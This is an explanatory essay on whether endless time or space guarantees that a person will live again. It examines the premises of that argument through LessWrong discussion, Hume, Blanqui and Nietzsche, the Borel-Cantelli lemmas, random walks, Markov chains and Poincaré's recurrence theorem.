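# Whether infinite time guarantees that you will live again

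## The argument that you will live again, and its premises

Eternal recurrence is the idea that whatever happens now has happened before and will happen again, without end. In *Eternal Recurrence*, the philosopher Michael Huemer traces it in the Western tradition at least as far back as Seneca, the Roman Stoic. A modern version relies on probability rather than cosmic cycles. If time never ends, or space is infinite, then even an extremely improbable arrangement of matter seems bound to occur again, and your body and brain are one such arrangement. Some people conclude that death is not the end of you. The argument uses ideas from probability theory, physics, cosmology and the philosophy of personal identity, and it fails if it misuses any one of them.

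In 2015 Algon, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, gave the everyday version of the argument in a post called *On immortality*. Quantum mechanics assigns only probabilities to what particles will do, so any structure has some chance of assembling itself by accident, anywhere. For something as complex as a brain, the expected wait is vastly longer than the current age of the universe. But if the universe lasts forever, any finite wait eventually ends, and so does the next one, so the brain forms infinitely many times. (Physicists call a conscious brain that forms by random fluctuation a Boltzmann brain, after Ludwig Boltzmann.) Every other combination of atoms forms too, including a copy of the whole present universe with you in it.

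Algon argues that the copy would be you by comparing people to books. We call two books with identical contents the same book, and a person is likewise only a structure. One objection is that a life that merely replays, with no memory of earlier runs, is hardly immortality. Algon answers that the laws are not deterministic, so a return of your present state can lead to a different future, and endless returns lead to every possible one. In some of those futures, your body reassembles itself just after your last thought and goes on living.

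The post thus describes two ways of living again, which are easy to confuse. In one, your life replays from birth, and at best you get the same years again. In the other, a new body continues from where yours left off. That would give you new years, but the body would need your memories as they stood at the end and surroundings in which it could survive. A commenter objected that a Boltzmann brain vanishes an instant after it forms, too soon to count as living again. Algon replied that whole galaxies recur as well, so some of the copies have somewhere to live. After the discussion, Algon added a note at the top of the post saying that their confidence in the argument had dropped from a little under 70 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. Algon expressed relief at this, because Algon thinks an infinite universe full of minds would be a terrible place.

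Set out in order, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

- A: An event that has a non-zero chance in each of endlessly many periods happens again.
- B: Physics gives a life like yours such a chance, or else forces physical states to return.
- C: The universe offers endless periods, or endless regions.
- D: The person who recurs is you.
- E: So you should expect to live again.

### What would defeat each step

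Chance, in premise A, means the objective probability that a physical process will have a given outcome. A fair die, for example, has a one in six chance of showing a four. The premise looks obvious because people picture repeated throws of the same die. Those throws are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. Draws from a pack of cards are not independent if you keep the cards, because each draw changes what is left. If you throw the die forever, a four comes up with probability one. That is the highest probability an outcome can have, but an endless run of throws without a four is still logically possible.

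A fails if the chance of an event never reaches zero but shrinks fast enough. One commenter on *On immortality* proposed a chance that falls exponentially with time. Suppose it is 1/4 in the first period, 1/8 in the second, and keeps halving. These chances add up to 1/2, so the event has at most an even chance of ever happening, however long the universe lasts. Algon objected that the physical rules for calculating the chances never change. That may be true, but the chances also depend on the state of the universe, which does change. The commenter was right, so A is false as it stands and needs a further condition on how fast the chances may fall.

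Premise B has an "or" because physics could produce a return in two ways. A random process could keep giving your life a chance of recurring, or the laws of motion could carry a system back to where it was, as they do a frictionless pendulum. In the second case, the argument doesn't need premise A. Both cases require a definition of a return. Huemer points out that two particles can be at infinitely many different distances from each other, so any exact state has probability zero and should not be expected to repeat. A state close to the original can repeat, however. The tolerance is how far the later state may differ and still count as a return. With a tolerance of one second, for example, a clock hand returns to noon whenever it comes within a second of the mark. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, suggests a trillionth of the radius of a proton for every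 particle in the galaxy. This is far stricter than survival requires, since the particles in your body shift by much more than that between heartbeats. But any tolerance above zero, however strict, allows a region of possible states instead of a single point, and a region can have a probability above zero.

Saying how large such a region is requires a measure, a rule that assigns sizes or weights to sets of states, times or observers. Length is a familiar example. Infinitely many numbers lie between 2 and 5, but the interval has length 3, so a number picked evenly from it falls below 3 with probability 1/3. This calculation divides by the total length, so it doesn't work on an endless line, where "picked evenly" has no meaning. An infinite total is also how B can fail. If the states open to the universe form an unbounded range, a system may keep moving through new states and never return.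 B also fails if some process cannot be undone.

Premise C concerns both endless time and endless space. Endless time gives you duplicates who live after you and match you as closely as one chooses to require, while endless space gives you distant duplicates who are alive now. Schwitzgebel treats the two separately and finds both plausible. Telescopes reach about 46.5 billion light years in every direction, and he sees no evidence that space has an edge beyond that or that time ever stops. But a duplicate who is alive now on a remote planet does not bring you back, because that person is already living alongside you and your death changes nothing for them. Endless space helps the argument only to the extent that distant worlds develop at different times, so that some of your duplicates are born after you die. C is false if both time and space are finite. C also doesn't help if time is endless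 but later periods are too empty to offer any real chance of a duplicate, which is the same problem that A faces.

Even if a duplicate does appear, Premise D would fail if that person were exactly like you without being you. Two copies of a novel are the same book in the sense that they contain the same text, but they are two books in the sense that you can burn one and keep the other. Algon's comparison relies on the first sense, and someone who fears death is probably asking about the second. Schwitzgebel accepts the duplicates but doubts that they are you, particularly if they arise by luck and have no special causal connection with you. The dispute goes back to the Roman poet Lucretius, and the philosopher Christian Loew has reopened it in connection with Boltzmann's physics.

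For someone certain of A to D, the step to E is nearly a formality, but nobody is certain of them. E concerns credence, a person's degree of belief, which may differ from the chance. Once a tossed coin has landed under someone's hand, the chance of heads is one or zero, but your credence can reasonably still be a half. A reader who gives each of the four premises a credence of 0.8, and treats them as independent, should give all four together a credence of only about 0.41 (0.8⁴). Low credence in this argument does not rule out its conclusion, since other arguments may support it. Huemer has one that starts from the fact that you are alive now.

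If the premises are all true, infinitely many future people are you. Some of them recover in hospital while others soon vanish in empty space, and it is unclear which you should expect to be. Answering that takes a self-locating belief, which is a belief about who, where or when you are, rather than about what the world is like. For example, a man who wakes after a long illness may know the whole calendar and still not know what day it is. Because there are infinitely many people of both kinds, counting them doesn't settle which you should expect to be, and different measures give different answers. So E could fail as a guide to what lies ahead of you even if a later life is guaranteed.

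### Hume, Blanqui and Nietzsche

The older versions of the argument rely more on counting than on chance. They hold that the world can be arranged in only so many ways, so its arrangements must repeat. In Part VIII of David Hume's *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion* (1779, reproduced by Hume Texts Online), the sceptic Philo revives the hypothesis of the Greek atomist Epicurus, but supposes that matter is finite where Epicurus took it to be infinite. A finite number of particles allows only finitely many arrangements, so over an eternal duration each of them "must be tried an infinite number of times". Philo concludes that our world, down to its smallest events, has existed before and will exist again.

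Philo wants to show that blind matter could form an orderly world by chance, without a designer, and he has little interest in immortality. He puts the odds against any such system, including his own, at a thousand or a million to one. When his opponent Cleanthes asks why matter should have supplied so many conveniences that survival does not require, such as a second eye or camels for the deserts of Arabia, Philo admits that the hypothesis is "incomplete and imperfect".

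If particles can be arranged in only finitely many ways and time is endless, some arrangement must repeat, but it need not be the present one, and some arrangements may never occur. For example, a machine that turns a die to show one, two, three, over and over forever, will never show a four. Also, if distances vary continuously, even finitely many particles can be arranged in infinitely many ways.

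The French revolutionary Auguste Blanqui added endless space to Philo's eternal time. He wrote *Eternity by the Stars* (1872) while he was a prisoner in 1871, held in near-total isolation in a sea fortress off Brittany. He relied on the recent discovery, made by splitting starlight into its colours, that the Sun and stars contain many of the chemical elements known on Earth. Chemists then counted 64 elements, and Blanqui allowed for about a hundred. He reasoned that so few elements can form only a finite, though enormous, number of different solar systems. Infinite space holds infinitely many solar systems, so it must be full of copies. Some contain earths that match ours in every stone and person up to today and then diverge, and on other earths the English lose at Waterloo. Blanqui wrote, "Everything that you could have been in this world, you actually are somewhere else." He thought the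 duplicates were so rare that a search of a hundred thousand times the space within reach of the telescopes might turn up one.

Blanqui noticed the gap in this reasoning but did not close it. He concedes that infinitely many worlds might all be copies of a single type, then says that of course they are not. But if one type could fill all of space, there could also be a single Earth among infinitely many copies of other worlds. To rule that out, he compares nature to someone who draws every lot from an urn before repeating any. Nothing in his astronomy shows that nature produces every type of world before repeating one. On premise D he says briefly, "They are us, after all." He admits that many people would rather have three or four more years of their present life.

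Friedrich Nietzsche is the philosopher most readers associate with recurrence, and he used the idea in two ways. One is a thought experiment in section 341 of *The Gay Science* (1882). A demon tells you that you must live this same life "once more and innumerable times more", with every pain and joy in the same order, down to the spider and the moonlight between the trees. Nietzsche asks whether you would curse the demon or call him a god. The passage gives no reason to believe the demon, and readers don't need one to answer the question. In an 1881 notebook entry, translated by Ferrer (2021) in *Nietzsche's notebook of 1881*, he remarks that the mere thought of a possibility can shake and transform us, as the possibility of eternal damnation once did.

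Many scholars therefore treat recurrence only as a test of one's attitude to life, but Nietzsche's notebooks count against this. *The Eternal Return* (D'Iorio, 2014) shows that the notebook of 1881 contains a series of rational arguments for recurrence, and that Nietzsche held material back for a scientific treatise. He was also joining an existing debate, in which the philosophers Eugen Dühring and Otto Caspari had brought up endless repetition as an absurd consequence of a rival's system. Nietzsche embraced that consequence. In one note, he separates the two infinities of premise C, granting that identical worlds succeed one another in time and asking whether he must also accept identical worlds side by side in space.

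Nietzsche's fullest physical argument is in a note from the spring of 1888. He argues that the world consists of a definite quantity of force and a definite number of centres of force, so it can "pass through a calculable number of combinations", and that in infinite time it reaches each of them infinitely often. To the objection that the world might run down and stop, he answers that in an infinite past it would have done so already. That reply depends on the past being infinite, and the main argument has the same flaw as Philo's, since a definite number of combinations does not mean that the world must pass through them all. Sinhababu, in *Nietzsche on the Eternal Recurrence*, judges the argument more favourably. He follows historians of physics who see in the note a rough anticipation of a theorem that Henri Poincaré published in 1890, though he thinks the expansion of the universe makes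 recurrence as Nietzsche imagined it extremely unlikely.

Nietzsche also concludes that each combination fixes everything that follows it, so that history runs in identical circles. This conclusion requires determinism. Without it, Sinhababu notes, exact repetitions of your life would be scattered among lives that begin the same way but turn out differently. Algon's hope of a longer life depends on those variations.

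## How to tell whether endless chances make an event certain

Premise A holds for repeated throws of a die. Suppose an event has the same chance p in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it never happens in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, the chance of at least one occurrence is one half after about 693,000 trials, 63 per cent after a million and 99.995 per cent after ten million. For any p above zero, (1 − p)ⁿ approaches zero as n grows, so in an endless run the event happens with probability one. The same reasoning applies to the endless trials that remain after each occurrence, so the event happens infinitely often with probability one.

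The size of p affects only the length of the wait. An event has an even chance of happening within about 0.7/p trials, so one with a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰ per trial needs around 7 × 10⁹⁹ trials, which infinite time allows. If p varies but never drops below some fixed value above zero, the event is at least as likely to happen eventually as one whose chance always equals that value. The argument therefore holds even if a brain is absurdly unlikely to assemble itself. It may fail only if the chance keeps falling toward zero or the trials are not independent.

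### When the chance keeps falling

Samish (2004), in *Math Problem*, reproduces an email exchange about a lottery that runs every week forever. His correspondent Stathis Papaioannou imagined joining in the second week. The chance of winning is 1/4 that week, 1/9 in the third, 1/16 in the fourth and 1/t² in week t. It never reaches zero, and the draws are independent.

The chance of never winning is the product of the weekly chances of losing, 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 and so on. Each factor, 1 − 1/t², equals (t − 1)(t + 1)/t², and almost everything cancels. The product is 3/4 after week two, 2/3 after week three, 5/8 after week four and (t + 1)/(2t) after week t, which approaches 1/2. Someone who plays forever therefore has an even chance of never winning. Samish had instead added up the weekly chances of winning on a spreadsheet, and was puzzled to get 0.644. That sum is the average number of wins,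 which is higher than the chance of winning at all because some players win more than once.

If the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but the chance of losing every trial so far is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on. This product equals 1/t after the trial whose chance is 1/t, so it does go to zero. The same calculation works from any later starting point, so the event happens infinitely often with probability one. It becomes very rare, though, with about 13 successes expected in the first million trials and only about seven more by the billionth. The average wait for the first success is infinite.

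The two cases differ in their totals. The chances 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to about 0.645, while 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to infinity. Two theorems known as the Borel-Cantelli lemmas turn this difference into a general rule. Biró and Curbelo (2020), in *Weak independence of events and the converse of the Borel-Cantelli Lemma*, state both:

- First lemma: if the chances add up to a finite number, then with probability one the event happens only finitely many times.
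- Second lemma: if the chances add up to infinity and the trials are independent, then with probability one the event happens infinitely many times.

The first lemma does not require independence. The chance that the event happens at some point after period n is at most the sum of the chances after n, and if the total over all periods is finite, that sum shrinks to zero as n grows. The proof of the second lemma uses the fact that 1 − x is never larger than e⁻ˣ. The chance of an unbroken run of failures is therefore at most e raised to minus the sum of the chances so far, which goes to zero as the sum grows without limit.

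A very small difference in how fast the chances shrink can decide which of the two lemmas applies. Chances of 1/n add up to infinity, but chances of 1/n^1.01 do not, even though after a million periods the latter are only 13 per cent lower. No finite record of how often something happens could distinguish them. Anyone who says that a life like yours will recur because its chance never reaches zero therefore needs a theory of how that chance changes in the distant future. The expansion of the universe is one reason to think it might fall.

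### A coin that may have no tails

In the discussion under *On immortality*, Algon defended premise A with a short calculation. The expected number of times an event happens is its chance per period multiplied by the number of periods. If time is infinite, this number is infinite, so the event must happen.

An event may never happen even if its probabilities over endless chances add up to infinity. Suppose a bag holds a fair coin and a coin with heads on both sides, and someone draws one at random and tosses it forever. Before the draw, the probability of tails is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 on every toss. These probabilities add up to infinity, so the expected number of tails is infinite. Yet with probability 1/2 the drawn coin has two heads, and tails never comes up. The expected number is still infinite because it is an average over the two coins, and averaging infinity with zero gives infinity.

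The second lemma doesn't apply here because the tosses are not independent for someone who cannot see which coin it is. Every head is some evidence for the two-headed coin, so the probability of tails on the next toss falls from 1/4 at the start to 1/6 after one head, 1/10 after two and 1/2050 after ten. Over an endless run of heads, these probabilities add up to only about 0.63.

Biró and Curbelo compare conditions weaker than independence, including an exact test that builds on a theorem by Bruss. The test adds up the chances that the event happens in each period after a chosen starting period, given that it has not happened since the start. If the total is infinite for every possible starting period, the event happens infinitely often with probability one. Otherwise, that probability is less than one. For rolling a four on a die, each chance is 1/6, so the total is always infinite. For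 the mixed coin, the total from the first starting period is finite, so it fails the test.

Paul Lévy proved a related result in 1937 that applies to each history separately, and *Criteria for Borel-Cantelli lemmas with applications to Markov chains and dynamical systems* (Dedecker, Merlevède and Rio, 2019) restates it. In each period, the event has some chance of happening, given everything that has happened before. With probability one, the event happens infinitely often if these chances add up to infinity, and only finitely often if they don't. If the mixed coin ever shows tails, it must be fair, so the chance of tails is 1/2 on every later toss and the total is infinite. If it shows heads forever, the chances of tails add up to only about 0.63.

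The coin's chance of tails is either 1/2 or zero. The 1/4 is a credence, which averages the two possibilities because nobody knows which is true. Someone who is unsure about the physics of recurrence is in the same position. Suppose you give half your credence to a theory on which every billion years brings the same tiny, independent chance of a duplicate of you, and half to a theory on which no duplicate can ever form. Your credence that a duplicate will form in a given period is then above zero and never falls from one period to the next. But your credence that one will ever form should still be only a half, even given endless time, because waiting does not change which theory is true.

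### Processes that wander off

In the mixed coin, the dependence comes from ignorance, but it can also come from the process itself, even when you know all the chances. ChaosMote, a mathematician who joined the same LessWrong discussion, gave a random walk as an example. A particle starts at zero on an endless line and at each step moves one place, to the right with chance 9/10 or to the left with chance 1/10. It can be back at zero only after an even number of steps, half of them to the left. The chance of this is 0.18 at step two, 0.049 at step four and 0.015 at step six. It is above zero at every even step, but it falls so fast that the chances over infinite time add up to 0.25, which is the expected number of returns.

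The chance of ever returning is lower, at 0.2. A particle one place to the right of zero gets back to zero with chance 1/9, the ratio of the two step chances, by a formula in *Random Walks and Electric Networks*. A particle one place to the left is sure to get back. The chance of a return is therefore 9/10 × 1/9 + 1/10 × 1 = 0.2. Bazant's *Problem Set 3 Solutions* derives the general formula 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the chance of a step to the right, which also gives 0.2. The expected number of returns is higher because after each return the particle has another 0.2 chance of returning, and 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 0.25. A particle that has drifted ten places to the right has a chance of about one in 3.5 billion of ever returning to zero.

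The particle follows the same rule at every step, as Algon said the universe does, but its chance of being at zero falls because the rule keeps moving it further away.

A random walker may never return to the start even if the rule favours no direction. Another commenter in the thread described a maze in which every path leads to a junction with four new paths. At each junction, the walker picks at random among five paths, four leading onward and one leading back, so the chance of going onward is 4/5. The chance of ever returning to the start is 1/4. The commenter suggested that the possible states of the universe might be arranged like this.

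A random walk with no drift can also fail to return to its starting point. If a particle on an endless line or flat grid moves at each step to any neighbouring point with equal chance, it returns with probability one. On a three-dimensional grid, where each point has six neighbours, the probability is only about 0.34. George Pólya proved in 1921 that this probability is below one, and McCrea and Whipple calculated it in 1940, according to *A086230*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

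The answer again depends on whether a sum is infinite. As *Random Walks and Electric Networks* shows, the chance of being back at the start after 2n steps falls roughly as 1/√n on a line, as 1/n on a flat grid and as 1/n^1.5 in three dimensions. Adding these chances over all n gives the expected number of returns, which is infinite in the first two cases but finite in the third. The second lemma does not apply, because the visits are not independent, but another argument does. After each return, the particle has the same chance of leaving for good. If that chance were above zero, it would eventually do so, and the expected number of returns would be finite. An infinite expected number therefore means that a return has probability one. Even so, the average time to return on a line is infinite.

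ChaosMote added that two particles wandering independently in three dimensions may never meet again after meeting once. Their separation behaves like a single walk, so the probability that they meet again is also 0.34. Rebuilding a body would take far more than one such meeting. But the result assumes unlimited empty space and two particular particles. In a closed box they would keep meeting, and in a space full of similar particles, others could take their place.

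### Dead ends and closed systems

A process can also lose its chance by entering an absorbing state, which it can never leave. University of Maryland's *Absorbing Markov Chains* describes a game like deuce in tennis, where a player needs a two-point lead to win. The two winning states are absorbing. If the players are evenly matched and the scores are level, the next two points have a 1/2 chance of ending the game and otherwise make the scores level again. The scores could be level after any even number of points, but the chance falls from 1/2 after two points to 1/4 after four and 1/1024 after twenty. On average, the scores return to level once.

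Endless chances don't make an event certain if the process can first enter an absorbing state, which is one it can never leave. Suppose that each year brings a one in a million chance of the event you are hoping for, and a one in a thousand chance of an absorbing state that rules it out. The reasoning that makes the event certain in an endless series of trials applies equally to the absorbing state, which is a thousand times more likely to come first. The probability that the event comes first is therefore 1/1001, or about 0.1 per cent.

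ChaosMote also described a case in which premise A holds. A Markov chain moves between states in steps, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. By a theorem in Lancaster University's *Markov chains*, if a chain has finitely many states and can get from any state to any other, each state recurs with probability one.

*Inevitable Actualization* (Schock, 2025) gives an example of a chain that moves at random among three states, A, B and S. From A, the chain stays put or moves to B, with equal chance. From B, it moves to A with chance 0.1, stays with chance 0.8 and moves to S with chance 0.1. From S, it moves to A with chance 0.6 or to B with chance 0.4. From any state, the chain has at least a 4 per cent chance of reaching S within two steps. The chance is lowest from S itself, because the chain must move to B and straight back, with chance 0.4 × 0.1. This minimum holds whatever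 happened earlier, so the chance of missing S for 2k steps is at most 0.96ᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows. In the long run, the chain spends about 7 per cent of its time in S.

The same proof works for any other finite chain. Each state has a route to the target with a chance above zero, and because there are finitely many states, one of these chances is the smallest and serves as the floor. With infinitely many states, there may be no smallest chance. In the walk with chances of 9/10 and 1/10, the particle can also get from every position to every other, but its chance of getting home shrinks towards zero as it moves away.

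For this reason, ChaosMote thought recurrence was more plausible in a finite universe than in an infinite one, and suspected that it would fail in a universe that can grow without limit. The claim about finite universes is right for a system with finitely many states and fixed chances of moving between them, provided that every state can be reached from every other. A physical system may not meet these conditions. Systems that follow deterministic laws need a different theorem, which Poincaré published in 1890.

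### Dependence that fades

Most real processes fall between dice rolls, which are independent, and flips of the mixed coin, which all depend on one hidden fact. Today's weather affects tomorrow's but is almost no help in predicting the weather a year from now. The second lemma still holds under this kind of dependence if the influence fades fast enough.

Panraksa (2026), in *Finite-sample Borel-Cantelli inequalities under mixing conditions*, calculates how long dependence between periods can delay an event. If what happens in one period has no bearing on anything more than m periods later, and the chances over the first N periods add up to S, the event happens at least once in those periods with probability at least 1 − e^(−S/(m+1)). For an event with a one in a million chance per period and an influence that lasts nine periods, the probability reaches one half within about 6.9 million periods,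 ten times as long as for independent trials. The delay is longest when the trials come in batches of ten identical results, because each batch then amounts to one independent trial.

Usually the past has some influence on events however far ahead they are. Mathematicians measure this influence by φ(n), the most that knowing the whole process up to now can change the chance of anything that happens n or more periods ahead. Panraksa's bound gives a guarantee only once φ(n) has fallen below the chance of the event, which could take many periods if the event is very rare. If φ(n) is at most 1/2 at a distance of one period and this limit halves with every further period, the one in a million event has at least an even chance of having happened within about 29 million periods. For the mixed coin, φ(n) never falls towards zero, because a single tail reveals which coin is used for all later tosses.

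The second lemma can fail when the influence of the past fades slowly and the target shrinks over time. Dedecker and colleagues study Markov chains of this kind and show that the chances of a hit can add up to infinity even though the hits eventually stop. With a fixed target, a much weaker condition is enough. If the statistics of the process never change, and the process cannot become confined to one part of its range, the fraction of periods in which it hits the target approaches the chance of a hit. The mixed coin's statistics never change either, but it fails the second requirement because it is confined to one coin from the start.

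### Why having happened once is not enough

In the discussion, Algon also argued for premise A on the grounds that the universe produced us within a finite time, so we had some chance of occurring and will therefore occur again in an infinite universe. This argument is appealing because it seems to rely on the plain fact that you exist instead of speculation about physics.

But your existence shows at most that you had a chance under the conditions that led to you, not that those conditions will return. ChaosMote's particle is certain to start at zero, but the chance that it ever returns there is only 0.2. Some events cannot happen twice. In an endless series of coin tosses, the first head comes exactly once, with probability one, and its chance is zero in every later period.

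An event can happen even if its probability was zero. Suppose a machine picks a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The chance that the number falls in a given stretch equals the length of that stretch, and a single point has no length, so every exact number has probability zero. The machine still picks one of them. If it keeps picking forever, each later pick has zero chance of matching the first. Adding up infinitely many zeros gives zero, so with probability one the first number never returns. Exact physical states are like these numbers, which is why Huemer does not expect them to repeat.

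If a later pick only has to come within a millionth of the first to count as a repeat, each one has a two in a million chance, unless the first was right at the edge of the interval. The chance of at least one repeat reaches 50% after about 347,000 picks. Matching more numbers takes far longer. If the machine picks ten independent numbers at a time and each must come within a thousandth of its original, the chance of a match is about 10⁻²⁷ per attempt. That chance is above zero and does not fall, so an endless series of attempts succeeds with probability one.

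An event with probability one is not logically necessary, because outcomes with probability zero can still happen. If you toss a fair coin forever, each toss halves the probability of any particular sequence, so every endless sequence, including all heads, has probability zero, yet one of them will occur. This makes little practical difference, since someone who had shown that they would live again with probability one would have no reason to worry about the exceptions.

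### Schock's "inevitable actualization"

Schock combines several of these conditions in one principle, which holds that a physically possible state will occur with probability one if time supplies an endless sequence of trials, the state's chances across those trials add up to infinity, and the influence of earlier trials fades fast enough. Schock calls the second requirement the persistence condition and warns that absorbing states or rapidly falling chances break it. This principle is much better than the slogan that whatever can happen will happen. The mathematics is also sound when φ itself has a finite sum, by a known theorem that Dedecker and colleagues cite.

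Schock goes too far in calling the persistence condition necessary. By the first lemma, an infinite sum is necessary for a state to occur infinitely often, but it isn't always necessary for the state to occur once. In a series of coin tosses, the first head comes on toss one with chance 1/2, on toss two with chance 1/4, on toss three with chance 1/8, and so on. These chances add up to only one, yet the first head comes eventually with probability one. An infinite sum isn't needed here because whether the first head comes on a given toss depends on the earlier tosses. If it has not come yet, it still lies ahead. Schock is right about independent trials if none of them is certain to succeed. The distinction matters because one later life would be enough for you to live again.

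A more serious problem is the definition of an occurrence. To exclude Boltzmann brains that flash in and out of existence, Schock requires a state to last for some minimum time and to have a suitable causal history. A real oak must have been an acorn and a seedling, so atoms that happen to form an oak by chance do not count. But Schock later argues that the persistence condition can hold in an almost empty universe because random vacuum fluctuations could produce any physically possible state at a roughly constant rate. An oak formed this way would not have grown from an acorn, so the process that is supposed to satisfy the persistence condition produces things that the definition excludes. Schock could reply that a fluctuation might start a whole new world in which oaks grow normally. That would need its own proof that the chance persists, and Schock concedes that nobody can yet show that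 anything as complex as an organism has a chance above zero of arising through the required kind of history.

Schock also presents inevitable actualization as a third category of truth, between the necessary and the contingent. One argument is that if a coin is tossed forever, both heads and tails are inevitable, although tails is the negation of heads. In most logics of necessity, a statement and its negation cannot both be necessary, so Schock concludes that this kind of inevitability follows a logic of its own. But the two inevitable statements are "heads comes up at some time" and "tails comes up at some time", which are compatible. The negation of the first is "heads never comes up", which has probability zero. The example therefore gives no reason to add a category beyond ordinary probability one. Without that category, Schock's result is a version of the second Borel-Cantelli lemma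 for dependent trials. It implies that a life like yours would occur again with probability one if its chances added up to infinity, but it doesn't show that they do.

### Questions to ask

Anyone who claims that endless time makes an event certain should be able to answer these questions:

- What counts as the event, and how close does a repetition have to be?
- Is the probability per period a chance that the process really has, or a credence that covers theories on which the event is impossible?
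- If the event has not happened by some late date, what is its chance in each period after that, and do those chances add up to infinity?
- Can the process get stuck, or keep moving into new states from which a return is less and less likely?
- Does the conclusion require the event to happen once more, or infinitely often?

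## How to tell whether a physical system returns to an earlier state

The tests in the previous section apply to chances. Premise B can also hold if deterministic laws make physical states return, and Poincaré's theorem gives conditions under which they do. The theorem represents the state of a whole system as a single point.

The position and momentum (mass times velocity) of a bead sliding along a straight wire determine how it will move. A point on a graph, with position on one axis and momentum on the other, therefore represents the bead's complete state. As the bead moves, the point traces a path across the graph. A particle in ordinary space needs three numbers for its position and three for its momentum, so the state of N particles is a point in a space of 6N dimensions, called the system's phase space. For a cubic centimetre of air, this space has more than 10²⁰ dimensions. A region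 of phase space contains all the states that fit some description, such as "within the tolerance of the present state". Poincaré's theorem measures a region by its volume, the many-dimensional version of area.

### Poincaré's theorem

*Recurrence Theorems* (Wallace 2013) begins with a system that has finitely many states and a law that never leads from two different states to the same next state. Such a system always returns to its starting state. It eventually runs out of new states and has to re-enter an old one. The first state it re-enters must be the starting state, since any other would have two predecessors. A dealer who keeps shuffling a pack of cards in exactly the same way, for instance, always gets the original order back. With a perfect riffle that leaves the top card on top, a pack of 52 takes eight shuffles.

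A gas has infinitely many states, so this argument doesn't apply to it. Poincaré's theorem uses volume in place of the number of states, and it has two conditions:

- The motion preserves volume. If you follow all the states in a region for an hour, the region they end up in may have a different shape, but it has the same volume.
- The total volume of the states open to the system is finite.

If both conditions hold, almost every state in any region of non-zero volume eventually returns to that region. "Almost every" means the exceptions have a total volume of zero.

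To prove this, suppose we check the system once a second, and let T be the set of states in the region that never return to the region. After one second, the states in T occupy a new set T₁, after two seconds T₂, and so on, all with the same volume as T. No two of these sets overlap. If T₃ and T₅ shared a state, for example, tracing it back three seconds would give a state in both T and T₂. That state would have started in T and returned two seconds later, but states in T never return. So T, T₁, T₂ and the rest are infinitely many separate sets of equal volume inside a finite total volume, which is possible only if each has zero volume.

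Almost every state in the region also returns infinitely often, because a state that stopped returning would be in T at its last visit. Poincaré's proof lacked the modern theory of measure. Constantin Carathéodory added that part in 1919, as Sinhababu notes.

In classical mechanics, isolated systems meet the first condition by Liouville's theorem. The second condition can fail because momentum has no upper limit in general. For a gas in a sealed box, the walls limit the positions and the fixed total energy limits the momenta, so the volume is finite and the recurrence theorem applies. Wallace points out that this also requires a lower limit on the potential energy. Newtonian gravity between point masses has no such limit. The masses release more and more energy as they approach each other, so their momenta can grow without bound. The recurrence theorem therefore does not cover a box of Newtonian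 stars.

### Two particles that never return

Huemer, in *Existence Is Evidence of Immortality*, describes a universe that contains only two particles, one metre apart and separating faster than escape velocity. They will never be one metre apart again. The motion preserves volume, but because the particles have unlimited room, the sets in the proof can move outward forever without overlapping. In *Eternal Recurrence*, he writes that a fixed total energy confines a system to a finite region of its state space. His two particles have a fixed total energy and still move apart forever, so this claim is wrong unless something also confines their positions.

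Huemer mentions the bounded region when stating the theorem, but not the preservation of volume. McCutcheon points out the omission in *Existence Is Not Evidence for Immortality* and changes the example so that the two particles move apart ever more slowly, and the distance between them approaches a limit it never reaches. The particles stay within a bounded region but never return to an earlier state.

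Suppose the distance left to the limit halves every second. If it starts between 8 and 12 millimetres, it is between 4 and 6 after one second and between 2 and 3 after two. Like the sets in the proof, these ranges never overlap. But their widths are 4, 2, 1, 1/2 millimetres and so on, which add up to only 8 millimetres. Infinitely many separate ranges can fit into a finite space if they shrink fast enough.

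Friction has the same effect. A swinging pendulum slows to a stop, and many different starting states lead to nearly the same final state. But friction appears only because this description leaves out the air molecules that carry the energy away. If you include them, the motion preserves volume again. The theorem therefore applies to a whole isolated system, not to an open part of it, such as your body, which exchanges air, food and heat with its surroundings. But if a sealed room with you inside returned close to its present state, you would too.

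### Exact and approximate returns

In 1907, the German philosopher Georg Simmel published a counterexample to Nietzsche's claim that a finite world must repeat exactly. Three wheels of equal size turn on one axle, each with a mark on its rim, and the marks start in a line. The second wheel turns twice as fast as the first, and the third turns 1/π times as fast as the first. The first two marks line up only when the first wheel has made a whole number of turns, n. The third wheel has then made n/π turns, which is never a whole number because π is not a ratio of whole numbers. So the three marks never line up exactly again. According to *The eternal recurrence of the same* (Loeb, 2010), even Nietzsche's admirers have made concessions to Simmel on exact recurrence ever since.

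The marks do come very close to lining up, though. When the first wheel has made 22 turns, the third has made 7.003, which leaves its mark about one degree out. After 355 turns of the first wheel, the error is only 0.0035 degrees. For any tolerance above zero, the marks line up within it infinitely often. Poincaré's theorem implies this, since the three angles have a finite range and steady turning preserves volume. Simmel's example is a good objection to Nietzsche, but it barely weakens the argument that you will live again, which needs only an approximate return.

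### Returning is not the same as going everywhere

Simmel's wheels come back close to every position they have been in, but they never come near many other positions. Whenever the first wheel is a quarter turn past its starting position, the second is a half turn past its own, so the first is never at a quarter turn while the second is at its starting position. Wallace gives a similar example in which points circle the axis of a cylinder at speeds that depend on their height. Each point returns close to where it began but never changes height.

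A system that visits every region of its phase space must be ergodic, which means that the space cannot be divided into two parts of non-zero volume that the system never crosses between. From almost every starting state, an ergodic system enters every region of non-zero volume infinitely often. In the long run, the share of time it spends in a region equals the region's share of the total volume. Mathematicians have proved ergodicity for some idealised gases of hard balls, but not for most realistic systems. Two frictionless pendulums that don't affect each other are not ergodic, since each keeps its own energy forever.

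Poincaré's theorem covers only a system's return to the neighbourhood of a state it has already been in. Loew overstates this in *Boltzmannian Immortality* when he writes that, by the theorem, a suitably bounded universe is extremely likely to come arbitrarily close to every possible macrostate (a state described by large-scale quantities such as temperature and pressure). That would require ergodicity. Huemer's wording is better, since he claims only that the system returns close to its initial state.

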